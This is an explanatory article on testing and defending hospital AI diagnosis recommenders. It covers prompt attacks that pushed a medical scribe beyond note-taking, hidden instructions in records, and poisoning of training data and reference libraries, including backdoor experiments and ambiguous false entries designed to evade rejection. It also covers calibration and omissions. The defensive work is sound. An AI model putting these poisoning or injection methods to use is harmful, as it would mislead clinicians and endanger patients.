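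Welsh makes a good case on harm, and he accurately describes the weakness as a known property of language models. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* notes that Reddit users had already found prompts that bypass such models' safeguards. But doctors may trust a hospital-approved tool more than a public chatbot, as Mindgard's Jim Nightingale argued. The test also showed that written instructions were not enough to keep the scribe to note-taking. The testers typed their prompts as users, so the test did not show whether a patient could achieve the same thing by speaking during a recorded consultation, which would be a much more serious finding for a hospital.

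In a market-wide review of scribes, Australia's regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), examined 12 widely used products, including Heidi's. It found that eight had functions likely to make them medical devices and two were unlikely to be devices, according to Information Age's *AI medical scribes could face Australian regulatory hurdle*. The TGA needed more information about the other two. A health department spokesperson had told newsGP, the news site of Australia's college of general practitioners, that the TGA does not comment on individual products, so the totals don't settle the argument about Heidi.

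Users had also told the TGA that scribes frequently propose diagnoses or treatments the clinician had not mentioned, as newsGP reported earlier. Those users did not describe an attack, so a scribe can apparently act as a diagnosis recommender in ordinary use. Britain's regulator, the MHRA (2026), confirmed in July that software that only transcribes or summarises is not a medical device, but that software intended to support diagnosis is. Heidi now plans to move openly into the second category by suggesting clinical decisions, according to Information Age's *Australia's Heidi plans GP AI agents, nears unicorn status*.

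### A test procedure

A hospital can test a copy of the recommender that has no connection to real patients. The testers take, say, 50 cases whose correct diagnosis is known and make a second version of each with a single change. They should send both versions through the normal route. For instance, if the threat model includes tampered letters, the letter should go through the hospital's scanner, because pasting its text into the model would bypass any filter on the way.

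Every alteration must be medically possible, and a clinician from the relevant specialty should check it. *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, a review of published tests, records whether each study involved such a specialist, and several did not. Automatic rules can help, but they must allow the abnormal values found in sick patients. Liu's rules, for example, capped systolic blood pressure at 140 for anyone under 60, a value that many real emergency patients exceed.

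The testers also have to decide beforehand what the right response is. A hidden instruction or an imperceptible change to a scan should leave the ranking as it was. Changing a heart rate from 112 to a false 70 can reasonably alter the ranking, because the system ought to rank a clot lower for a patient whose heart really beats at 70. In that case, the testers should check whether the software flags that the new value contradicts the rest of the record.

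Errors need to be weighted by harm as well as counted, since swapping the third and fourth diagnoses rarely matters but removing the clot from the list could kill someone. Clinicians can set the weights before the test begins. Lee and colleagues had five clinicians agree on a harm level for each scenario, based on the possible consequences, whether they could be reversed and whether regulators warn against the treatment. In the invented hospital, a minor error has a weight of 1, a serious one 10 and a life-threatening one 100. The table shows how many more errors each of two versions of the recommender made in 100 altered cases than in the clean versions of those cases.

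| Invented version | Minor | Serious | Life-threatening | All errors | Harm score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 2 | 0 | 22 | 40 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 3 | 7 | 322 |

Version B makes a third as many errors but is far more dangerous. The weights are a matter of judgement, so the hospital should publish the error counts beside the score.

A language model can give different answers to identical input, so the testers need to repeat each case. If an attack succeeds with probability *p* in each run, and the runs are independent, then:

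probability of missing it in *n* runs = (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If an attack works one time in ten, a single run will miss it 90% of the time, ten runs 35% of the time and thirty runs 4% of the time. But repeating one case does not replace testing different cases. The 108 attacked conversations in the JAMA Network Open study were three runs of each of 36 combinations of model and scenario, so they contain less information than 108 separate scenarios would.

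The hospital should repeat the whole test after every change to the model, its standing instructions or its data sources. It should keep some of the cases secret from the supplier, who could otherwise adjust the product to pass them. The hospital also needs to know when the model changes, which it doesn't always. *Heidi Health Model Residence*, a public information request by Marcus, quotes Health New Zealand's security assessment of the Heidi scribe, which recorded under version tracking that the supplier had provided "no clarity" about where the model resides. A hospital can require advance notice of new versions in the contract.

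Computing costs need not prevent regular testing. In *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors*, AI agents followed a written specification to carry out a four-part audit of classifiers, including two kinds of altered-input attack. Two of the three models completed all 18 of their runs, at total costs of $8 and $12 respectively. Because a person wrote the agents' instructions and nobody has independently validated the score they calculated, a clinician still has to choose the cases and judge the harm.

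### What the defences stop and miss

| Defence | What it can stop | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Separating instructions from data | Many hidden instructions | False statements, altered measurements |
| Training on altered cases | Small changes similar to those in training | Stronger or unfamiliar attacks |
| Checking output against contraindication rules | A dangerous drug for a patient whose record shows the risk | A diagnosis or test missing from the list |
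| Limiting what the model may do | Orders without approval, access to other patients' records | A wrong ranking on the doctor's screen |

Developers can separate instructions from data by marking outside text and training the model to treat it only as content. This lowers the risk, but the model still processes both as text and may follow a well-disguised instruction. A stricter method is to extract facts into fixed fields, such as a number for the heart rate and a date for the last operation, and give the recommender only those fields. A field that accepts only a date will block a written instruction but not a false date. The recommender also loses any useful detail in the original text that has no field.

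Contraindication rules use ordinary software to compare each drug the model suggests with the patient's allergies, pregnancies and current medicines, and block dangerous combinations however convincing the model's reasons are. Such a rule would have blocked thalidomide in the JAMA Network Open scenario if the pregnancy was in the record. It would not detect a hidden instruction that lowered the invented patient's probability of a clot from 40% to 4%, because no drug on the screen would be wrong for her. This gap is large because omissions made up about three quarters of the severe errors that Wu and colleagues found. The hospital can narrow it with a rule that keeps pulmonary embolism and its test on the screen for any breathless patient with recent surgery and a fast heart rate, wherever the model ranks them.

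Limiting what the model can access and do reduces the damage from an attack, though it doesn't make the model's suggestions any safer. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* gives the example of a prompt that asks for a list of all patients with HIV. If the software can open only the current patient's record, that request fails even when the model follows the prompt. If the recommender cannot place orders, a doctor has to agree to a false suggestion before it reaches the pharmacy.

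The hospital should test its defences together, with attacks designed to avoid each one, because multiplying their separate success rates can overstate the protection. Suppose that, when tested separately, marking stops 80% of hidden instructions and the output rules stop 60%. If the rules work equally well against every attack, only 8% of the instructions get through both defences. But if all the instructions that get past the marking remove a diagnosis instead of adding a drug, the output rules, which check for contraindications, stop none of them, and 20% get through.

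As a further check, the software can rank each case twice, with and without the outside documents. If a single letter lowers the estimated probability of a clot from 40% to 4%, the screen can show both figures and the passage that caused the change. A genuine letter can have the same effect, for instance by reporting that a scan ruled out a clot yesterday, so the doctor would have to read the passage and perhaps call the hospital that sent it.

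## Protecting the data and documents the system learns from

An attacker can tamper with the data and documents that the recommender uses for every patient, as well as with one patient's records. Data poisoning of the training data uses false examples to change the model's weights. An attacker can also poison the reference library, the guidelines and articles that the software searches for each case. This changes the text the model receives but not its weights.

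| | Training data | Reference library |
|---|---|---|
| Who can write to it | Staff who enter or label records; for a language model, anyone who publishes on the web | The library's editors, the supplier, the publisher of any source it copies automatically |
| What changes | The model's weights | The text in the prompt |
| How long the damage lasts | Until developers replace the model | Until someone removes the document |
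| How to undo it | Return to an older model, or retrain without the false material | Remove the document and rebuild the search index |

*Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) lists radiology technicians, pathology staff, data analysts and research coordinators among the people who could plant false records in a hospital's training data. These staff need no special privileges, because adding records is part of their job. Doctors can also add false examples when they accept or reject the system's recommendations, since some developers use those responses for training. Ordinary use of the system creates false labels too, even without an attacker.

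Far more people can publish on the web. In early 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher in Gothenburg, and her team invented an eye condition called bixonimania and described it in two blog posts and two preprints, papers that have not been peer reviewed. By April, Copilot and Gemini were presenting the condition as real, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. Some scientists also cited the preprints, although the team had written in one that it was entirely made up.

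Chatbots can search the web while they answer, so it is unclear from this episode whether they picked up the false text through training or retrieval. The preprint server has since taken the papers down, which helps systems that look them up but not models already trained on them.

### Medical misinformation in training text

Alber and colleagues measured the effect of false training text in a 2025 study in *Nature Medicine*. They replaced a tiny part of the Pile, a large public collection of text for training language models, with false medical articles written by a language model. In the vaccine test, they replaced one million of 100 billion tokens (words and word fragments), or 0.001%, according to a passage quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*. This took 2,000 articles, which cost $5 to generate. Harmful content in the trained model's output rose by 4.8%.

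*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* notes that the model's scores on standard benchmarks did not change. A likely reason is that a benchmark averages over many subjects. If five of the 1,000 questions on a medical test are about blood clots after surgery, a model that has learned false claims about clots could get all five wrong and lose only half a percentage point. That is less than the random error on a test of this size, which is about one point for a model that scores 85%. The researchers also found the harmful answers by using prompts designed to provoke them, and ordinary exam questions are not designed to do that. A hospital therefore needs its own questions on the subjects where false advice would do the most damage.

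Alber and colleagues proposed checking the model's output against a knowledge graph, a database of medical concepts and the relations between them, for example that heparin treats pulmonary embolism. Their software flags claims that the graph does not support. According to the same review, it caught 91.9% of harmful outputs, and 81.3% of its flags were correct. (The review gives 85.7% for the F1 score, which combines the two, but these figures imply 86.3%.)

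A smaller share of the flags would be correct in a hospital where harmful answers are rare. Assuming half of the tested outputs were harmful, the software must have flagged about 21% of the harmless ones. At that rate, in a hospital where one answer in a hundred is harmful, only about 4% of flags would be correct, and doctors might learn to dismiss them as they did drug alerts. The check also can't flag a diagnosis that the model leaves out. The graph itself needs protection because developers build such graphs from published papers. Yang, Xu and colleagues investigated in *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models* whether an attacker could corrupt such a graph with machine-written text.

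A few hundred planted documents can corrupt a language model even when its training set is very large. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 72 language models trained from scratch. The researchers planted documents that taught a model to produce gibberish after a certain phrase and to behave normally otherwise, which is called a backdoor. The backdoor failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size up to 13 billion weights, although the largest models trained on over 20 times more clean text than the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training text.

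Gibberish is a crude effect and easy to measure. The experiment does not show that 250 articles could make a model repeat a false medical claim, which has to compete with true text on the same subject. Abtahi and colleagues apply such numbers to hospitals. In one scenario, 250 planted images among a million cause a model to miss early lung cancers in certain groups of patients. They present their scenarios as projections, not documented incidents.

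False material is hard to remove once a model has learned it. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text weakened a backdoor only slowly. According to Hackaday's *Examining the Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Data Poisoning* (2025), Alber and colleagues found that neither later adjustments to the model nor document retrieval repaired the damage. Filtering the data before training is not reliable either. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) tested several filters, including a language model given a full description of the attack, and concluded that poisoning can survive such defences. The surest remedy is to retrain without the false material, but developers can do this only if they know which records or documents to leave out.

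### False entries in the reference library

An attacker can poison a library with very few documents, since the software only has to retrieve one of them. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of attacks, cites an experiment in which the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time with five planted documents for each question. This kind of attack requires knowing the question in advance.

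Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) removed that requirement in *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. They attacked systems that search a library for the image most similar to a patient's and give the model the text stored with it. They planted 40 entries, less than 1% of each library, with images altered to be retrieved for many different patients.

Plainly false texts often fail to mislead such a system because its models have already learned a good deal of medicine and tend to reject or correct texts that contradict it. Very slight changes have too little influence on the answer. The researchers therefore changed the texts at points where doctors might reasonably disagree, such as how severe a finding is, which of two similar-looking diseases is present, or how soon the patient needs another scan. For example, a report that describes a large,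 recent clot as a small, old one is wrong but medically possible, so the model is less likely to reject it.

Across five models and five datasets of chest X-rays and tissue samples, the attack reduced performance by 8.78% on average. This average includes cases in which the software did not retrieve a planted entry. The effect could be much larger when it did retrieve one. On one set of multiple-choice questions about X-rays, scored so that guessing earns 0, GPT-5 scored 81.2% with a clean library, 74.7% with no library and 44.4% when it received a planted entry. The cases with planted entries may have been harder than the rest, so the attack may not explain the whole gap.

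Ambiguous wording accounts for only part of the damage. When GPT-5 received planted entries, it scored 3 to 10 points lower on the four sets of X-ray questions with the ambiguous texts than with texts from an older attack not designed for medicine. Simple filters for unusual images, unusual texts or mismatched pairs barely reduced how often the software retrieved the planted entries.

A hospital can't count on the model to detect poisoned data. *Distributed Denial of Science* (2026) gave AI agents research tasks in which they could retrieve a poisoned dataset. The agents detected the problem in about 7% of the runs in which they retrieved it, and no combination of agent and prompt had a detection rate above 14%. Some agents credited the dataset with signs of reliability that it did not have.

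### Outdated guidelines and look-alike diseases

A document can also mislead a model because it is old. *Learning When to Trust Medical Knowledge* (Zhang, Zeng and Xin, 2026) includes this case in a benchmark of misleading medical texts. For each of more than 2,000 multiple-choice exam questions, a language model wrote a passage supporting one wrong answer. Some passages quoted an outdated guideline, some matched the symptoms to a look-alike disease, and some reversed a contraindication, making a dangerous drug appear safe or a safe one dangerous. Others gave subtle support to a wrong option. Three automated judges kept only the subtly wrong passages, and human reviewers confirmed 93.9% of a sample as plausible and misleading.

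Accuracy fell from 85.7% to 33.3% when a system simply used the passage it received. This is close to a worst case, because the writer of each passage knew the question and was trying to induce a specific wrong answer. In contrast, a hospital's library would contain mostly genuine documents.

The proposed defence generates five candidate answers to every question. The model produces four: one without the document, one with it, one after reviewing the reasoning, and one after comparing the document with its own knowledge. The fifth comes from a second model, which checks the answer given without the document. A small statistical program, trained on questions with known answers, then estimates how likely each candidate is to be correct. It keeps the answer given without the document unless another is clearly better. If the second model rates the document as trustworthy, the program chooses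 between the two candidates that rely most on outside material.

The main comparison used the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The table shows the percentage of correct answers:

| Use of the document | Exam questions, misleading passage | Harder questions, misleading passage | Ordinary exam questions | Questions about research papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 86.4 | 72.9 | 85.7 | 48.1 |
| Always | 54.7 | 34.1 | 87.1 | 69.7 |
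| Proposed defence | 88.1 | 68.2 | 88.8 | 70.5 |

The defence avoids the large losses that come from trusting a misleading passage or ignoring a paper that contains the answer. On the harder questions, though, ignoring the document was slightly better, by about four questions in a small set. The defence also needs almost six model calls per question and a supply of cases with known answers. It relies on the second model to recognise bad documents, and that model was about 93% accurate on the kinds of attack in the benchmark. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that an unfamiliar attack could weaken the defence.

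### A procedure for every change

Much of the protection is ordinary data security. In May 2025 the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, and its US and foreign partners recommended digitally signing trusted revisions of data and recording where the data came from. Atlantic Council's *Securing AI Data Supply Chain* (2025) also says that existing practices cover many of the risks, but that defending against poisoning requires filtering the content itself as well, which those practices do not adequately do.

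The invented hospital starts by recording the origin of every source. For a guideline, it records the publisher, the date, the version, who approved it and the date its next review is due. For a training example, it records which department supplied the data and who entered the diagnosis. If one source turns out to be false, staff can find everything else that came from it.

The hospital should store a copy of each file with a hash, a short code computed from the content that changes if anyone alters a single character. Recording only the file's web address is not enough, because the content there can change. For example, LAION-400M, a public set of images and captions, is a list of web addresses. An attacker can take over lapsed addresses and replace their content, and the survey of attacks cites a method that could poison 0.01% of the dataset this way for about $60.

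The person who approves a document signs its hash with a private key, and the recommender rejects any file without a valid signature. The same applies to the model file, since *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* (Han, Nebelung and colleagues, 2024) showed that an attacker can target the model's stored knowledge directly. A signature proves who approved a version and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the content is true. Practice Fusion, for example, could have signed its opioid alert.

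Few people should be able to write to the library or the training set, and nobody should approve their own changes. Limiting each contributor to a percentage of the training data offers little protection. In a set of a million records, a 1% limit still lets one contributor add 10,000 false records, 40 times the 250 poisoned documents in the experiment by Souly and colleagues.

The reviewer should see the old and new wording of each change side by side. A clinician from the relevant specialty checks doses and contraindications. The clinician also checks words such as "moderate" or "chronic" and the recommended time until the next scan, because ambiguous falsehoods are most effective there.

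Once an update is approved, staff rerun a fixed set of cases before it goes live. If the leading diagnosis changes in three of 200 cases and the new guideline explains only two of the changes, staff hold the update until they understand the third. They also correct the expected answers whenever medical advice really changes, or the test will favour outdated documents. These cases can't reveal a backdoor unless one of them contains its trigger.

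If something goes wrong, staff roll the system back to the last version they trust. They can restore a document library in minutes, provided they also clear the search index and any stored answers. They can then use a log of the documents used for each patient to identify whose care to review. Rolling back a model is harder. Abtahi and colleagues estimate that poisoning often goes unnoticed for six to twelve months, although nobody has measured this. They suggest comparing the current model with its two predecessors, but say this method is unvalidated. If a hospital retrains every three months, the comparison would cover only six months, so after a twelve-month delay all three models could have been trained on the false records. The hospital should keep older versions for longer, along with a list of the data used for each.

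### What a locked library costs

Strict control also keeps out good documents. Zhang and colleagues found that always using the document raised accuracy by about 22 points on questions about research papers, but by only 1.3 points on ordinary exam questions. A misleading passage lowered it by about 32 points. If those figures held in practice, the library would do more harm than good once about 4% of its passages on familiar questions were misleading. For questions the model needs the document to answer, the threshold would be about 40%. The comparison is rough because it combines different sets of questions, but it suggests that documents on new research and new drugs, which the model has not learned about, justify the fastest review.

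Delaying updates for review can affect more patients than an attack. Suppose the invented hospital receives 50 genuine updates a year, and each would change the suggestion for two patients a day. If review takes 14 days, 1,400 patients a year get suggestions based on the old advice. The altered guideline in the earlier example changed the leading suggestion for 300 patients before anyone found it, so review would have to stop about five such documents a year to make up for the delay. If a false suggestion does ten times as much harm as an outdated one, stopping about one every two years would be enough. Shortening review to two days would reduce the number of patients affected by the delay from 1,400 to 200 a year.

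Most of a two-week wait is probably time in a queue, so the hospital can shorten it without dropping any checks. Urgent safety notices from a known regulator could go to a clinician on call the same day. The hospital could let any senior doctor suspend a document at once but require a second person to confirm the decision within a day, because an attacker might also want to remove a correct guideline. While a new guideline waits for approval, the screen can show doctors a link to it without giving the text to the model.

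The hospital should also log documents that reviewers reject or leave waiting, along with the reason and the reviewer's name, because leaving out a genuine guideline can distort suggestions too, as it did in the Practice Fusion case.

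## Checking what the displayed probabilities mean and what the list leaves out

The percentages on the screen can be wrong even if nobody has tampered with the records, the documents or the model. A recommender can rank patients correctly by risk and still give every one of them the wrong probability. Suppose it gives three patients a 10%, 20% and 40% probability of a clot when the true figures are 5%, 10% and 20%. The area under the curve depends only on the order, so it is the same for both sets of figures.

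*Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* (Williams, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model can still rank patients well after its probabilities have become less accurate. The researchers trained a model on emergency visits to an Australian hospital in 2016 and 2017 to predict which patients would need a bed, then ran it on 455,496 later visits. The area under the curve rose slightly, from 0.860 to an average of 0.875, but the expected calibration error, a measure explained below, almost quadrupled, from 0.012 to 0.047. The hospital could add up the patients' probabilities to forecast how many beds it needed each day, and that forecast went from almost exactly right to wrong by an average of 7.4 beds. This model predicted admissions, but diagnostic probabilities can become inaccurate in the same way.

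### Measuring calibration

To check calibration, staff group past patients by the probability the screen displayed and count how many in each group had the disease. The table shows this check for pulmonary embolism in 100 invented patients.

| Displayed probability | Patients | With a clot | Observed frequency | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 | 3 | 6% | 4 points |
| 40% | 30 | 6 | 20% | 20 points |
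| 80% | 20 | 12 | 60% | 20 points |

A calibration curve plots these groups as points, with the displayed probability on the horizontal axis and the observed frequency on the vertical. If the probabilities are right, the points lie on the diagonal. Here all three lie below it, so the recommender overstates the risk.

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, with each group weighted by its size:

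ECE = sum over groups of (share of patients in the group × |observed frequency − displayed probability|)

For the table, this is 0.5 × 0.04 + 0.3 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.12, or 12 percentage points.

The Brier score works on single patients instead of groups:

Brier score = average of (displayed probability − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a patient with the disease and 0 for one without

If the recommender displays an 80% probability of a clot, that patient adds 0.64 to the total before averaging if they have no clot and 0.04 if they have one. The invented recommender scores 0.145, and lower scores are better.

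A recommender can have a low ECE without being useful. If it gave all 100 patients a probability of 21%, the overall frequency of clots (the base rate), its ECE would be zero, but its output would not distinguish one patient from another. Its Brier score would be 0.166, which is base rate × (1 − base rate). A buyer should therefore compare a recommender's Brier score with the score of this constant guess. The displayed probabilities of 10%, 40% and 80% have a Brier score of 0.145. Replacing them with 6%, 20% and 60% would lower it to 0.124 without changing the order of any two patients.

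The ECE also doesn't show whether the probabilities are too high or too low. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Multimodal Large Language Models for Four-Class Benchmark* compared two language models on 200 cases of four blistering mouth diseases. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini Pro 3 had similar Brier scores for their leading diagnoses (0.104 and 0.109), but Claude's ECE was 0.251 and Gemini's was 0.083. Claude was probably right most of the time but underconfident, because overconfidence that large would almost certainly have produced a worse Brier score.

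### Different numbers that look the same on screen

The invented patient's 40% could be a classifier's score, a percentage written by a language model, or the share of repeated runs in which the model ranked a clot first. Only the classifier's score is based on the outcomes of earlier patients. Agreement across runs measures how stable the answer is, so a model that makes the same mistake in every run would show 100% for a wrong diagnosis.

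Developers can also use the probabilities that a language model assigns to the next words. *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) adds the logarithms of these probabilities for the words in each candidate disease's name, then rescales the results so that they total 1 across the candidates. According to the paper, a diagnosis that scores far above the others is not necessarily correct.

*Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models* (Gao, Myers and colleagues, 2025) compared several of these numbers on the same 660 hospital patients, whose diagnoses physicians had confirmed from the charts. The table gives the ECE for a classifier and for the language model Llama 3 70B, with each disease's frequency in brackets.

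| Source of the number | Sepsis (43%) | Arrhythmia (16%) | Heart failure (11%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on record data | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Llama, next-word probability | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Llama, written percentage | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.77 |
| Classifier trained on Llama's internal values | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

The next-word method's good result for sepsis looks like luck. It gave every patient a probability of about 33%, which happened to be fairly close to the frequency of sepsis and far from that of heart failure. Both the next-word and the written probabilities ranked patients no better than chance. The written percentages were also erratic. Adding the patient's sex to the prompt cut Llama's error for heart failure from 0.77 to 0.01, far more than that information could justify. The comparison favours the classifiers, which were trained on other patients at the same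 hospital, so their probabilities reflected roughly how common each disease was there. But the last row suggests that a hospital can use a language model to interpret the record and a classifier to estimate the probability.

Newer models are better calibrated, at least on exam questions. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) asked six models 2,000 multiple-choice questions and had each model rate its confidence in its answers. The average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.060 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.063 for GPT-5 and 0.127 for GPT-4o. Gemini 2.5 ranked second in accuracy but fifth in calibration because it was overconfident. Across the six models, ECE ranged from 0.041 for questions on skin disease to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, so a low overall ECE can coexist with poor calibration in one specialty.

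A model that always states 90% confidence and is always right has an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.10. Boie and colleagues are therefore wrong to take an ECE of 0.10 to mean at least one confidently wrong recommendation in ten. Confidence in an exam answer also isn't the probability that a patient has a disease, because an exam question has one correct option on a short list and its author has already selected the relevant facts.

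A model's stated confidence can be useless for judging whether its reading of a medical image is correct. In *Zero-shot multimodal large language models underperform a domain-trained CNN baseline*, an older model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, gave a confidence of 90 out of 100 for 99.4% of children's wrist X-rays. *Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Research* tested models on breast tissue images and found an average confidence of 67.6 in a condition where only about half the answers were correct, with no higher confidence for correct answers than for wrong ones.

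Agreement across runs gives some indication of whether an answer is correct, but less than a percentage suggests. The same breast tissue paper cites an earlier study in which agreement separated correct from incorrect answers with an area under the curve of 0.68 to 0.79. In *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*, models including o1 and DeepSeek-R1 repeated their answers far more consistently than their low accuracy warranted. Confidence scores also depend on the prompting method. In *Evaluating large language models for diagnostic reasoning from unstructured clinical narratives*, researchers asked models where in the brain a patient's seizures began. A confidence score calculated from the models' likelihood estimates rose by about 14% when the prompt included solved examples and by 35% when the researchers combined repeated answers.

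A written percentage can nevertheless be fairly well calibrated. *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* tested a language model's predictions of a dangerous loss of blood supply after a brain haemorrhage. It reports a calibration intercept, which is 0 when predictions are neither too high nor too low overall, and a slope, which is 1 when they are neither too extreme nor too moderate. In the first phase of care, the intercept was −0.04 and the slope 0.81, both compatible with perfect calibration, but by the third phase the model was overestimating the risk. Even the first-phase predictions were only a little more informative than the base rate. Their Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.187. Judging from the reported predictive values, about 30% of the patients had the complication, so predicting 30% for everyone would have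 scored about 0.21.

### Correcting for a different base rate

A hospital can correct a classifier's probabilities if it knows how its own base rate differs from the one in the training data. Suppose 20% of the breathless patients in the training data had a pulmonary embolism, but only 5% of those at the hospital do. The classifier displays a 40% probability of embolism for one of the hospital's breathless patients.

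The correction uses odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it isn't. A probability of 40% means odds of 0.40 / 0.60 = 0.667. The base rate of 20% means odds of 0.25 before the model considers any findings. Dividing the odds on the screen by these prior odds gives the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common this patient's findings are among people with a clot than among people without one:

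0.667 / 0.25 = 2.67

At the smaller hospital, the prior odds are 0.05 / 0.95 = 0.0526. Multiplying them by the likelihood ratio gives the corrected odds:

2.67 × 0.0526 = 0.140

To turn odds back into a probability, divide them by one plus the odds. The result is 0.140 / 1.140, or about 12%.

The correction also changes the order of the diagnoses. The invented list had pneumonia at 35%, heart failure at 15% and "other" at 10%. If those three keep their relative shares, the corrected list has pneumonia at 51%, heart failure at 22%, "other" at 15% and pulmonary embolism at 12%. Pulmonary embolism falls from first to last with no change in the patient.

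The method assumes that patients with a clot have the same mix of heart rates, fevers and recent operations at the smaller hospital as at the training site, and that the same is true of patients without one. This could easily be false. If ambulances take the sickest patients elsewhere, the smaller hospital's clot patients will have milder symptoms, and the same heart rate will be stronger or weaker evidence of a clot than it was at the training site. The method also assumes that the original 40% was correct at the training site. The correction doesn't apply to a percentage that a language model wrote, because there is no known base rate to divide out.

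### Common misreadings of the list

The top item on the list is not an established diagnosis. If pulmonary embolism leads with 40%, the patient is more likely to have something else, and a five-point lead over pneumonia may be smaller than the error in either figure. Language models can hide this uncertainty by settling on one answer. Futurism's *Millions of Americans Are Talking to AI* describes a study in which 21 models failed more than 80% of the time when the symptoms fitted several conditions, and 40% of the time in simpler cases with examination and laboratory results. The researchers observed that the models "collapse prematurely onto single answers".

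A list that adds up to 100% can also look complete when it isn't. *DDx-TRACE* (2026), a test based on 211 brain and nerve imaging cases, required models to give exactly four diagnoses with probabilities totalling 1. This format makes scoring easier but leaves no room for a fifth disease. If a recommender uses it for a patient with a torn aorta and omits that diagnosis, it will still divide 100% among four wrong ones. Requiring the probabilities to total 100% also treats the diseases as alternatives, although a patient can have pneumonia and a clot at the same time.

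Another mistake is to ignore a diagnosis because it is improbable. Suppose a different patient has an 80% probability of pneumonia and a 5% probability of pulmonary embolism. Suppose also that a few hours' delay does 2 units of harm if the patient has pneumonia and 100 if they have an embolism. The expected harm of waiting is the probability of the disease multiplied by the harm of the delay, which is 0.80 × 2 = 1.6 for pneumonia and 0.05 × 100 = 5 for embolism. The doctor should deal with the possible embolism first, although pneumonia is 16 times as probable.

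That doesn't settle what to do about it. An action is worth taking if:

probability × harm avoided if the disease is present > (1 − probability) × harm caused if it is absent

Suppose that, in a patient without a clot, a scan does 1 unit of harm through radiation and the injected dye, and an anticoagulant given without a scan does 10 units through bleeding.

| Action at a 5% probability | Expected harm avoided | Expected harm caused | Worth taking above |
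|---|---|---|---|
| Scan | 5.0 | 0.95 | 1% |
| Anticoagulant without a scan | 5.0 | 9.5 | 9% |

The doctor should order the scan and withhold the drug until the result arrives. The last column also shows when a calibration error would change the doctor's decision. At the smaller hospital, the displayed 40% and the corrected 12% are both above 9%, so the doctor would do the same with either. But a displayed 20% becomes 5% after correction, which is below 9%, so a doctor who relied on the displayed figure would give a drug that does more harm than good.

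### Harm from what the model leaves out

Checking the calibration of displayed diagnoses cannot reveal a diagnosis missing from the list or a test the model failed to suggest. Wu and colleagues measured such omissions in their study of primary care doctors' questions to specialists. For each case, three physicians rated possible actions on a scale from 1 to 9. Leaving out an action rated 7 or more counted as an omission, and recommending one rated 3 or less counted as a harmful suggestion. An error counted as severe only if all three raters gave it the highest level of harm. In the 2025 version of the study, omissions made up 76.6% of severe errors.

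A 2026 revision tested 20 newer models and four clinical tools that search the medical literature. The systems made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, with the lowest rates among the four clinical tools. Omissions accounted for more than 80% of these errors. In the revision, recommending nothing could cause severe harm in 37% of cases, compared with just over a quarter in the earlier version. That figure doesn't depend on any model, so the cases or the scoring must have changed, and comparing the two versions won't show how much models have improved.

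Wu and colleagues also randomised 101 physicians to different resources for different cases. The physicians wrote better plans with GPT-5.4 than with conventional resources, but they often left out appropriate actions that the model had suggested. An action missing from the final plan was therefore not always missing from the software's suggestions.

The program that scored the answers was strict and often counted an action as omitted when the model had only implied it. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a specialist might leave to the patient's own doctor. The team therefore describes its rates as indicators for these cases, not as the frequency of harm in practice. Because the study scored actions, it does not show how often a ranked list of diagnoses leaves out a dangerous disease.

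*IatroBench* (2026), a separate preregistered test, also supports this. It scored six models for harm from omissions and from harmful advice. The models' average scores ranged from 0.79 to 2.28 for omissions and from 0.09 to 0.61 for harmful advice. GPT-5.2 had the lowest score for harmful advice but the second-highest for omissions, as one would expect of a model that avoids risk by saying less. Claude Opus did the scoring but was also one of the six models, and it had the lowest omission score, so the ranking of the models is less reliable than the overall pattern.

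### Local checks before use

The hospital can run the recommender on several months of its own past patients, excluding any in the training data, without showing doctors the results. It should save each probability as the screen would have shown it, after any rounding.

Staff can start with a quick check by adding up the displayed probabilities and comparing the total with the number of patients who had the disease. In the table of 100 patients, the probabilities add up to 33 clots, but only 21 patients had one. Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model*, used such totals to forecast admissions at a children's hospital. Without retraining, the average error grew from 2.7 beds a day in 2019 to 10.6 in 2024, while the area under the curve fell only from 0.852 to 0.799. Even when the total matches,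 it can hide errors that cancel out. Suppose there are equal numbers of men and women, and the screen displays 40% for everyone. If 50% of the men and 30% of the women have a clot, the total will be right but the probability will be wrong for both groups. Staff should therefore draw a separate calibration curve for each important diagnosis, department and patient group.

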